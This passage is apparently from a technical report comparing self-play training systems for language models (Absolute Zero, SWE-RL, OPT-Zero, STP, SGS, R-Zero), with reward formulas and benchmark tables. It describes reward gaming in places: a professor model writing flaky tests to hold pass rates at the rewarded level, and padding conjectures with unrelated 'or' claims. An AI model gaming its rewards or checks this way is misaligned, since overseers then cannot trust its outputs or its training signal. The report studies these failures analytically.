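The professor loses 1 point for a program that fails the filters. It earns 1 − p for a valid problem, or 0 if p is 0 or 1.

Zhao and colleagues write that "tasks of moderate difficulty" are rewarded most, but the formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the student solves at least once.

Measuring the pass rate from only eight attempts weakens this preference, because all eight attempts at a very hard problem will usually fail, and the problem then earns no reward. If the true pass rate is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

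| True pass rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.29 |
| 0.125 | 34% | 0.53 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.10 |

The professor therefore does best with problems that the student solves about a quarter of the time. If the student made more attempts at each problem, the best problems would be harder.

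*CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − p as a common reward for difficulty and proposes rewarding the professor for where it moves the student instead. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a smaller change, giving Absolute Zero's professor the highest reward for a pass rate of one half, as in R-Zero, a system that marks answers by majority vote. Final accuracy on their validation questions fell by 2%.

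### Mathematics scores after practice on code

Zhao and colleagues trained two main versions for 500 steps. One started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, and the other from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a variant specialised for code. They tested both on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems. The training used only programs, but average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points respectively. Average programming scores rose by 3.2 and 5.0 points.

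The table compares them with models that other groups trained on problems people had selected. SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero used mainly math problems, and AceCoder used coding problems.

| Model | Starting model | Human-selected problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
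| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, no further training | | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder (rule-based reward) | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their coder version beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and when Absolute Zero was trained from that same model, it scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. That version did about as well as SimpleRL-Zoo and Alibaba's instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 46.7. So for this model, invented problems worked roughly as well as human ones, but not better.

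The paper's comparison of how well code practice carries over to mathematics also needs care. Six models trained on human-selected code problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, but four of them started from the instruction-trained model, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than Absolute Zero's gain of 15.2.

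The overall average rose more for bigger coder models, by 5.7 points at 3B (three billion parameters), 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. The 14B model began with a lower mathematics score than the 7B, 20.2 against 23.9, so the tests may have understated its ability before training. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected mathematics. It also wrote some reasoning that worried the researchers.

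Small differences in these averages mean little. Two of the mathematics tests have 30 questions each, and the models answered each question once. One more correct answer on either test raises the mathematics average by about 0.6 points.

### How much the professor's training added

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using the version that started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Average |
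|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Professor sees no past triplets | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No training in the professor's role | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The full system gained 7.0 points, compared with 5.6 without training the professor's role. Rewarding the professor therefore added 1.4 points, a fifth of the total. Showing the professor past triplets, so that it could write something different, added 3.0. Even without its own training, the professor changed as the student learned, because the two shared weights, so the small gain from rewarding it doesn't show that a frozen professor would do as well.

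People also helped the professor by writing its instructions. They told it to write a program that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning" and suggested ingredients such as trees, recursion and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones). So even with "zero data", people still told the model what a good problem looks like.

Several attempts to improve the professor failed. Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference. When the researchers asked the professor to build new programs out of old ones, it often wrapped an old program in a new one that added nothing. Starting the store with human-written programs from LeetCode, a collection of coding puzzles, raised programming scores at first, but they levelled off at about the same point as without them. Mathematics scores were lower.

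The researchers also found that the professor's comments in the code sometimes explained what a program did. Removing the comments made the problems harder but hurt performance significantly, perhaps because the student couldn't solve some problems without the hints. Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing those hurt performance too, so the final system leaves them in. A problem can therefore have a high pass rate because the professor leaked the answer rather than because the student found it easy.

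Chae and colleagues confirmed that the professor's problems get harder. They sampled 800 deduction problems from different points in training and had both the trained 7B coder model and its starting model attempt each one eight times. Later problems had lower pass rates. They concluded that the professor is the critical component, but harder problems alone don't establish that, and the small loss from leaving the professor untrained is evidence against it.

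### What the base model could already do

To test whether Absolute Zero teaches a model to solve new problems, Chae and colleagues measured how often at least one of many attempts was correct. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%, its single-attempt score rises sharply, even though it could already solve the problem before training.

They tested the 3B and 7B coder models on programming and competition mathematics before and after training. The trained models did better when they had only a few attempts. With many attempts, the original models caught up and moved slightly ahead, though this lead was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from making good solutions more likely, not from finding solutions the original models could not reach.

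The paper also argues mathematically that the training can't produce a solution that the base model gives zero probability. This is correct but rules out little in practice, because a language model gives almost every sequence of words at least a tiny probability. The measurements are better evidence, but they cover short training runs of small models.

### What running the code contributed

Absolute Zero runs code both to filter out bad problems and to mark the student's answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained models to predict the output of Python programs, with the filter on or off. Some students were rewarded for matching the program's actual output, and others for agreeing with the rest of their 16 attempts, whether or not the answer was right. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program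 outputs one definite whole number.

| Filter | Student's marks come from | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | running the code | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Off | running the code | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Off | agreement | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

With the filter on, students learned almost as much from agreement as from true answers. Without it, training on Python destroyed the student's ability regardless of how answers were marked. The unfiltered problems came to include many programs whose output changed between runs, for instance because Python can order the same items differently each time, so a true answer from one run was of little use. In the artificial language, which rules out such programs, marking by running the code kept accuracy near its starting level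 without a filter. Marking by agreement still reduced accuracy, because the student's attempts had converged on the same answers, right or wrong.

Pu and colleagues also let some of the failed programs through. When they admitted just 5% of them, the gap in training between the agreement reward and the student's true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, although scores on separate test questions did not yet fall. The problem would not have been visible from the training rewards alone, since they rose as accuracy fell behind.

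The good results with agreement still depend on running the code, because the filter runs every program. They also come from one narrow task, and agreement may work less well where the student's most common answer is usually wrong.

### Planting bugs in real software

A checker also can't supply knowledge that its rules don't contain. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person who interacted only with a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python, but would not learn what programmers have built into large software projects. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore starts from real projects. One model plants bugs in them as the professor and repairs the bugs as the student.

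The system receives a working copy of a project, without a list of known bugs or instructions for running its tests. The professor explores the files, works out how to run the existing tests, and damages the code. It then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. It submits both sets of changes, along with a script that runs the tests and a program that reads the results.

The software checks all of this by running the code and tests. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in place. Weakening the tests must make some of those failures disappear. The software also restores each damaged file on its own. If no failing test then passes, that file had nothing to do with the bug, and the submission is rejected.

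The student receives the damaged project and a description, written in code, of the missing tests, but no explanation in English. The software deletes the project's change history, which might contain the original code. After the student finishes, the software restores the original test files, in case the student changed them, and runs the tests. The student receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can be used as a new problem because it leaves the project broken in a way that resembles a real programmer's mistake.

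The professor loses 1 point for a submission that fails the checks. For a valid bug, it receives −0.8 if the student always or never repairs the bug, and 1 − 1.8p otherwise, where p is the student's pass rate. The reward for valid bugs is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it favours the same pass rates.

Wei and colleagues trained a 32B coding model on 512 GPUs. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same projects. Both test sets describe problems in English, and the student never saw descriptions like these during self-play, so the skill carried over to a different form of task.

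The student learned least when the instructions just asked for bugs, which led the professor to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The student learned more when the professor had to remove large pieces of code, and most when the professor also undid past changes from the project's history. Training a student only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than continuing to create new ones.

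The pass rate, by contrast, hardly mattered. A professor that earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one produced almost as good a student. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy number gives the professor too little information about why a bug was hard. This is consistent with Absolute Zero, where training the professor helped only a little. In both systems, fresh and varied problems helped more than precise control of their difficulty.

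Wei and colleagues also describe ways for a capable professor to earn its full reward while teaching nothing. It could write a test that randomly fails three out of four attempts, which keeps the pass rate near the value that earns full reward whatever the student does. Requiring repeatable results would not solve this, because the result could depend on the exact text of the student's code. A professor could also stick to one skill. If the student struggles with long multiplication, the professor can keep adding digits to hold the pass rate steady, and never set any other kind of problem. Absolute Zero's filters would not prevent this.

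These strategies are theoretical, but they show a difference from Go, where longer self-play brings the program closer to the best strategy. A professor that fully optimised its reward might instead stop the student from learning. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the professor close to its original behaviour and basing its problems on a wide range of real code.

### Optimisation problems

Checkers other than code execution also suit this design. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero, which trains a model to turn practical planning problems into equations. The professor writes a story, the matching equations and a program to solve them. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solves the equations to obtain the correct answer. The student sees only the story and must write its own equations and program.

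One early story is about a company that makes two products. Each unit of A earns $5 and takes 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labour. Each unit of B earns $4 and takes 3 units of material and 2 hours. With 120 units of material and 100 hours available, the company earns the most, $177.50, by making 7.5 units of A and 35 of B.

OPT-Zero rewards the professor without directly using the student's pass rate, which would take many student attempts to measure for every proposal. An unsolvable problem receives no reward, and one whose accompanying program gives the wrong answer receives at most 0.3. The rest of the reward depends on the structure of the equations, such as how many variables and limits they contain and how closely the limits are connected. The system adjusts its size targets to match problems that the student solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and discards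 problems that the student always or never solves.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for about 73 hours on four GPUs and tested it on 1,492 problems from six collections. The table compares the trained model with the standard Qwen3-8B, the much larger general model GLM-5, and two models trained on annotated optimisation problems, SIRL and StepORLM. ComplexLP is one of the harder collections.

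| Model | Annotated examples | Average of the six collections | All problems | ComplexLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 59.9% | 71.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 (744B) | none | 81.5% | 85.9% | 70.3% |
| SIRL | 10,000 | 76.1% | 87.1% | 45.9% |
| StepORLM | 50,000 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| OPT-Zero | 0 | 81.6% | 90.3% | 58.6% |

OPT-Zero nearly matched StepORLM overall but was far behind it on ComplexLP. Training the professor made more difference than in Absolute Zero. Without that training, the average across the six collections fell from 81.6% to 75.1%. Most of the benefit came from rewarding the structure of the problems, since a professor rewarded only for correct problems brought the average to just 76.7%. The rest may have come from practice, because the professor has to write equations and working code, as the student does. Rewarding complicated code did not help Absolute Zero,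 perhaps because complicated code is a poorer guide to what its tests required.

Gurobi solves the equations correctly, but nothing outside the model checks that they match the story. The story about the two products leaves unclear whether the company can make half a unit. If it can't, the best plan is 8 units of A and 34 of B, for a profit of $176. The two answers differ by less than OPT-Zero's 1% training tolerance, so either would earn the reward. Discarding problems that the student never solves removes some stories with missing or contradictory details. But if the student makes the same wrong assumption as the professor, the problem stays in the training set and the student gets the full reward for misreading the story.

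## Conjecture and proof: invented theorems checked by a proof assistant

OPT-Zero's weak point was that Gurobi could not check whether the equations matched the story. In formal mathematics, the professor can write the problem directly in the checker's language, so there is no story to misread. Each problem is a statement to prove, and the checker is a proof assistant, usually Lean or the older Isabelle.

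### What Lean does and doesn't check

This is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : Int) (ha : a % 2 = 1) (hb : b % 2 = 1) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The part before `:=` states that if two whole numbers each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, their sum leaves a remainder of 0. The part after it is the proof, a single command called `omega`, which builds a chain of arithmetic steps. Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether to accept a proof, then checks every step against the stated theorem. If someone changes the last 0 to a 1, the theorem becomes false and Lean rejects any proof of it, even one that comes with a persuasive explanation.

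Checking a proof is stricter than running code. Running a program on ten inputs tests it only on those inputs, whereas the proof above covers every pair of odd numbers. Checking a proof is also stricter than checking a final answer, which a student can reach by luck or through two errors that cancel out.

A student could declare the theorem as a new axiom and then "prove" it from that axiom, so *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean, accepts only proofs that avoid forbidden axioms. It also notes that checking proofs this way depends on the kernel having no bugs, and mentions an exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed.

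When Lean accepts a proof, the statement is true, but even many failed attempts don't show whether a statement is false or just difficult. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) examined 20 statements that their system had failed to prove. The statements came from LeanWorkbook, a collection translated from ordinary mathematical English. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven were provable. Some of the others lacked an assumption that the original English had also left out.

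Lean also can't check whether a formal statement expresses what someone meant. It will accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because no such number exists. Most importantly, it can't check whether a theorem is interesting or useful. A professor could write true statements about the sums of particular numbers forever, and Lean would accept a proof of every one. Only the professor's reward can steer it towards more interesting or useful theorems.

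### Minimo, which starts from axioms

Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built Minimo in 2024 to learn mathematics without any human proofs. It starts from a neural network with random weights and the axioms of one small field, either propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic or group theory. The same network acts as professor and student.

When the network writes a conjecture, the software allows only symbols that keep the statement well formed, so even an untrained network produces statements that make sense. The network then looks for a proof using a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's.

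Minimo's professor is trained to propose statements that are hard but provable. The software rates a statement as harder when the network gave a lower probability to the proof it eventually found. It labels the conjectures by difficulty, trains the network to write statements that match the labels, and prompts it for hard ones in the next round. As the student learns, proofs that were improbable become more probable, so the professor has to keep finding harder statements.

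Most early proof searches fail, but a failed search often proves a different statement. Minimo treats that statement as if it had been the goal, which gives it extra statements with known proofs. Poesia and colleagues found that this made learning significantly more efficient. In all three fields, the network improved both at writing true, challenging conjectures and at proving them.

That result is notable for a system that began with only axioms, but the setting was small. According to Dong and Ma, training lasted only five rounds, and the student chose each proof step from a finite list, whereas the possible steps in Lean are unlimited. Minimo's results therefore can't be compared directly with later scores on standard Lean tests.

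### STP, which starts from known theorems

The Self-play Theorem Prover, or STP, starts with a language model already trained on Lean. Expert iteration, the usual way to improve such a model, has the student attempt a fixed list of theorems, train on its correct proofs and try again. Progress stalls once only hard theorems remain. At one point in Dong and Ma's experiments with Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved theorems succeeded.

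STP adds a professor, which the paper calls the conjecturer. (The student is the prover.) Dong and Ma first teach it what a related theorem looks like, using pairs of theorems from the same file of a human-written library whose proofs share a lemma, a smaller result used as a step. Each round of self-play then has four stages:

1. The professor receives a theorem that the student has already proved, the proof, and a lemma from it. It writes a new, related statement.
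2. The student makes 32 attempts at each selected conjecture and each unproved theorem on the original list. The software limits the number of conjectures so that they take no more than half the attempts.
3. Lean checks the proofs. The student trains on correct proofs from the last three rounds, leaving out problems that it solves at least half the time.
4. The software selects the best conjectures, and the professor trains to write more like them.

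The selection in the last stage serves as the professor's reward. A conjecture qualifies only if between one and eight of 32 attempts succeed, a pass rate of at most one quarter. The proof must also use the lemma given to the professor, so that the conjecture has some connection to the original theorem.

To improve quality, the software also divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture. It discards the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios, because a long statement with a short proof is probably needlessly complicated. It then gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the theorems still unproved. Otherwise, the professor could produce conjectures on only one topic that earns high rewards.

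Dong and Ma ran STP for 48 rounds in Lean, producing 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the best earlier system. Many of the statements are unprovable, and from their sample of 20, Dong and Ma estimated that the highest possible score is between 38.7% and 68.5%.

The next table shows results on separate test problems. A model counts as solving a problem if any of its 3,200 attempts succeeds. MiniF2F contains high-school competition problems, and ProofNet university-level ones.

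| Model | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, STP's starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| The same model after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 22.0% |
| STP, self-play on LeanWorkbook only | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| STP, with practice problems from both tests added | 65.0% | 23.9% |

The gain is large on high-school problems and small on university problems. The invented conjectures contributed to both. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model without them, using only its proofs of LeanWorkbook theorems, scores fell by about two to three points with 128 attempts per problem.

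Other systems have since scored much higher. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists 88.9% on MiniF2F for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 671 billion parameters, and 92.6% for a 32-billion-parameter prover that corrects its own attempts. The gain is larger on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. STP solved 8 of 644, while *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service, solved 670 of 672 by having DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash revise its proofs using Lean's feedback. Eureka's developers gave the model no extra training for the task, so a specialised professor and student loop is no longer necessary to do well on problems of this level.

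### AlphaProof and variants of a single problem

STP's professor invents problems to improve the student in general. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, also uses invented problems to prepare for one particular theorem.

AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof's main training used about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated them into formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof, as the student, then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and trained on every proof that Lean accepted. Because it could also train on disproofs, it could learn even from a faulty translation, such as one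 that dropped an assumption and became false.

The second stage begins when AlphaProof can't solve a problem. It then generates variations of the problem and trains on those it proves. In an interview summarised by Rute (2024) on the Lean community's forum, DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said the system might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Proving these special cases can teach the student a technique that also works in general.

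At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind kept this training running during the contest until AlphaProof found full solutions. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

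DeepMind's announcement doesn't give a score for AlphaProof without the variations, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't show how much the variations added beyond what three days of further searching would have achieved. A later, smaller experiment at Stanford tests the general idea more directly and also examines what happens when the professor learns too.

### True but worthless conjectures

Dong and Ma published three conjectures from STP's last round, hand-picked to show the professor's quality. One generalises a theorem about the sum of an infinite series by replacing a particular number with a variable, a. It also requires a to be between 0 and 1, although the result is true for every a. Another starts from the theorem that n − 1 always divides nᵏ − 1, leaving a remainder of 0. The professor weakened this to a remainder of at most 1. Dong and Ma call the new conjecture "somewhat unusual".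 It is true but adds nothing to the original theorem.

Longer training makes this worse. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a similar system for about 200 rounds and found that a professor rewarded mainly for difficulty learned to join unrelated claims with "or". Suppose the professor writes that for every whole number n, n² + n is divisible by 2, or by 3, or by 5, or by 7. Only the first claim is always true. A student that tries to prove one of the four, chosen at random, will succeed a quarter of the time. The statement looks hard enough to earn a good reward, but it only tests whether the student picks the right claim.

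In their experiment, the share of conjectures with "or" in the conclusion rose from under 10% in the original theorems to more than 80%, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The student also proved many more of the conjectures, so a developer who looked only at the amount of usable training material would have thought the system was improving.

In their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), the professor is given a theorem that the student has not yet solved and must write a simpler one that would help. A judge, which the paper calls the Guide, then grades the conjecture. The professor's reward is the judge's score multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the student's pass rate. The reward is zero for conjectures that the student never proves and for the easiest 30% in each round.

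The judge rates relevance to the unsolved theorem from 0 to 5 and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. It also notes whether any assumption is redundant. The score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where redundancy is 1 if there is an unnecessary assumption and 0 otherwise. A negative total counts as 0, and so does any conjecture with a complexity of 3 or 4. For example, a conjecture with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumption scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If its conclusion were a tangle of unrelated claims, with a complexity of 3, it would score 0 however relevant it was. Lean still checks the proofs, so a mistake by the judge may waste practice but can't teach the student a false proof.

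Bailey and colleagues tested SGS on 3,323 theorems, using copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for all three roles. They counted how many theorems the student had solved at least once and fitted a curve to estimate where the total would level off.

| Version | Professor sees unsolved theorems | Professor trains | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | yes | yes | yes | levels off at 67.1% |
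| No judge | yes | yes | no | levels off at 65.5% |
| Fixed professor | yes | no | no | below both, but better than no professor |
| No target theorem | no | yes | no | no better than no professor |

The judge made a modest difference, and the estimates are uncertain by about 1.1 points. Showing the professor the list of theorems the student needed to prove mattered more. Without it, the professor produced many difficult problems that were useless for proving those theorems.

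The fixed professor is the closest comparison with AlphaProof, which used an unchanging Gemini model to write its variations, according to Bailey and colleagues. The fixed professor helped, which supports DeepMind's approach, but the student gradually mastered the kinds of problem this professor could write and ran out of useful practice. A professor therefore has to change to remain useful over a long run, even though changing also lets it drift.

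SGS overtook STP after about a million attempts. After 6.3 million, its small model had solved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover solved in four attempts each. That comparison favours SGS, which had made nearly 1,900 attempts per theorem, counting its practice on conjectures. All these figures come from theorems the student was training on, so they measure success after repeated attempts at a fixed list more than general skill.

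The student's training method can also limit what the professor learns. When Bailey and colleagues trained the student with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its attempts at each problem became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, which left the professor with almost no reward to learn from, and SGS did no better than training the student without a professor. A simpler rule avoided this by training the student only on correct proofs of problems it solved no more than half the time.

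SGS also relies on human taste. The researchers wrote the judge's instructions by repeatedly reading the professor's conjectures, identifying faults, and telling the judge to mark conjectures down for them. The judge never learns, and Bailey and colleagues expect that harder theorems will require a judge that learns, because the kind of conjecture that helps the student will change as the student improves.

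*CompassPlay* tries to do without a judge's opinion. For each conjecture, the software calculates the direction in which training on it would move the student's weights, and rewards the professor when this is close to the direction from a verified proof of a related theorem on the list. Because a near copy of the related theorem would score very well, a second version also rewards novelty. The researchers tested both versions on the same 3,323 theorems but ran each method only once, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

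*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) examines when a loop of conjecture and proof can expand the set of theorems a student can prove. Earlier theory of self-play mostly covers competing agents, whereas the professor and student here cooperate.

The remedies all define which theorems are useful, relative to a list of theorems that people chose, but not which are interesting. Systems without such a list have made less progress. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop that rediscovered a research-level theorem, but leaves "deeper and more insightful" conjectures to future work.

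### Open problems solved in 2026

AI systems proved many open conjectures in 2026, often with proofs in Lean. For most of these results, the published accounts don't show whether the systems had trained on problems they set themselves.

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proving system, Aristotle, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The original wording was vague, so someone first had to decide what Erdős had meant, which Lean could not do. The paper describes how the proof came about but not how the companies trained their systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle as a fine-tuned model with a tree search and a separate process for reasoning in ordinary language. It also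 credits AxiomProver with proving Fel's conjecture, a research problem in algebra.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems. *Eureka* reports that a basic loop, in which a model writes a proof and revises it after feedback from Lean, solved the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. The solutions therefore didn't depend on the system's more elaborate parts, but this doesn't show what the underlying model had trained on. That is clearer for the AlphaProof results in *Formal Conjectures*, because the researchers switched off the training on variations for that test.

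The best-known case is the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents, running on an unreleased model, found such a breakdown. According to OpenAI's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the search took about 88 hours and the Lean formalisation and checking took another 17. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They may well have set each other smaller problems, but dividing up a proof is different from training on the results. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the model was trained on problems it posed itself.

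## R-Zero: invented problems marked by majority vote

Absolute Zero and STP can use only problems whose solutions a machine can check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not use a checker. Its professor writes mathematics questions in ordinary English, and the student's most common answer serves as the answer key, so R-Zero is a closed loop. Voting works only if the software can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but not for essays.

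### How a round works

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model. One becomes the professor (called the Challenger in the paper) and the other the student (the Solver). They train in turns, and each stays frozen while the other learns. A round has three stages:

1. The professor trains for five steps. Its instructions ask for an original competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The student answers each question several times, and the professor's reward depends on how far the answers agree.
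2. The professor writes 8,000 questions, and the student answers each one 10 times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The software keeps a question only if between three and seven of the 10 answers match its pseudo-label.
3. The student trains on these questions for 15 steps with GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The filter in the second stage removes questions that the student finds too easy and those it answers so inconsistently that the pseudo-label is unreliable. When Huang and colleagues left out the filter, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 30.41 to 24.26, and the mathematics average fell by 0.7 points.

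### A reward for disagreement

The professor's reward for a question is

1 − 2|p − ½| − (repetition penalty),

where p is the share of the student's answers that match the most common one. To calculate the penalty, the software groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch. If 32 questions in a batch of 128 are near copies of each other, each of them loses 0.25.

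Without the penalty, the reward peaks at p = 0.5, as p(1 − p) does. The table compares it with Absolute Zero's reward, 1 − p.

| p | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

However, p measures correctness in Absolute Zero and agreement among the student's answers in R-Zero. If one of ten attempts at an Absolute Zero problem is correct, running the code has confirmed that the problem has an answer and that the student can find it. In R-Zero, the same p of 0.1 means that the student gave ten different answers to the question, which may be very hard, ambiguous or impossible. R-Zero can't use 1 − p as its reward, because the professor would get the highest reward for questions that make no sense.

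In the counting problem from the start of this report, the true pass rate is 0.25, but five of the eight attempts give the same wrong answer. The agreement is therefore 0.625, and R-Zero's professor would receive a reward of 0.75. A question with an agreement of 0.5 receives the full reward whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

### Results over three rounds

Huang and colleagues tested two Qwen models and two OctoThinker models, which are versions of Meta's Llama that other researchers had trained further in mathematics. The table gives averages over seven mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning. The column for the untrained professor shows what the student gained from practising on questions written by the base model before it was trained as a professor.

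| Starting model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after three rounds | General, before | General, untrained professor | General, R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 49.07 | 26.34 | 28.52 | 31.15 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 54.69 | 31.98 | 31.29 | 34.50 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 29.32 | 7.47 | 10.04 | 11.12 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 38.52 | 11.70 | 21.30 | 23.00 |

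All four models improved, although they trained only on mathematics questions with unconfirmed answers. The paper's abstract reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 7.54 points in general reasoning, but its results table shows a gain of 4.81.

OctoThinker-8B's general score nearly doubled, and most of the gain came from the untrained professor's questions. The model started below 2% on one of the three tests, so it was probably learning to give answers in a usable form.

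Most of the improvement in mathematics came in the first round. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.58 to 48.06 in that round, then to 48.44 and 49.07. Training it on an untrained professor's questions raised it to 44.36, so training the professor added 3.7 points in one round. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the untrained professor provided about half of the final gain. Training the professor still helped more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero, where it added 1.4 points. This may be because an untrained professor's mathematics questions contain more faults than programs that have already run without crashing.

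Some individual scores fell. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 6.15% to 4.27% on the 2025 AIME, a hard 30-question competition exam, though it rose from 38.24% to 52.94% on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions. The AIME drop amounts to about half a question and could be due to chance, but Huang and colleagues also report that scores on some hard tests got worse in later rounds.

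R-Zero also helped when human answers were available. A model that went through R-Zero and then trained on a labelled set of mathematics problems scored 2.35 points higher than one that trained only on the labelled set.

### The answer key gets worse

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on 200 of the professor's questions from each round, treating answers from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, as correct. In a second, longer experiment, they used Google's Gemini the same way. The table shows both measurements for Qwen3-4B-Base.

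| Round | Correct pseudo-labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct pseudo-labels, according to Gemini | Student's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.07 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.52 |

GPT-4o and Gemini can both be wrong, especially about badly written questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both columns fall steadily. The questions also got harder, since the student from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on the third round's.

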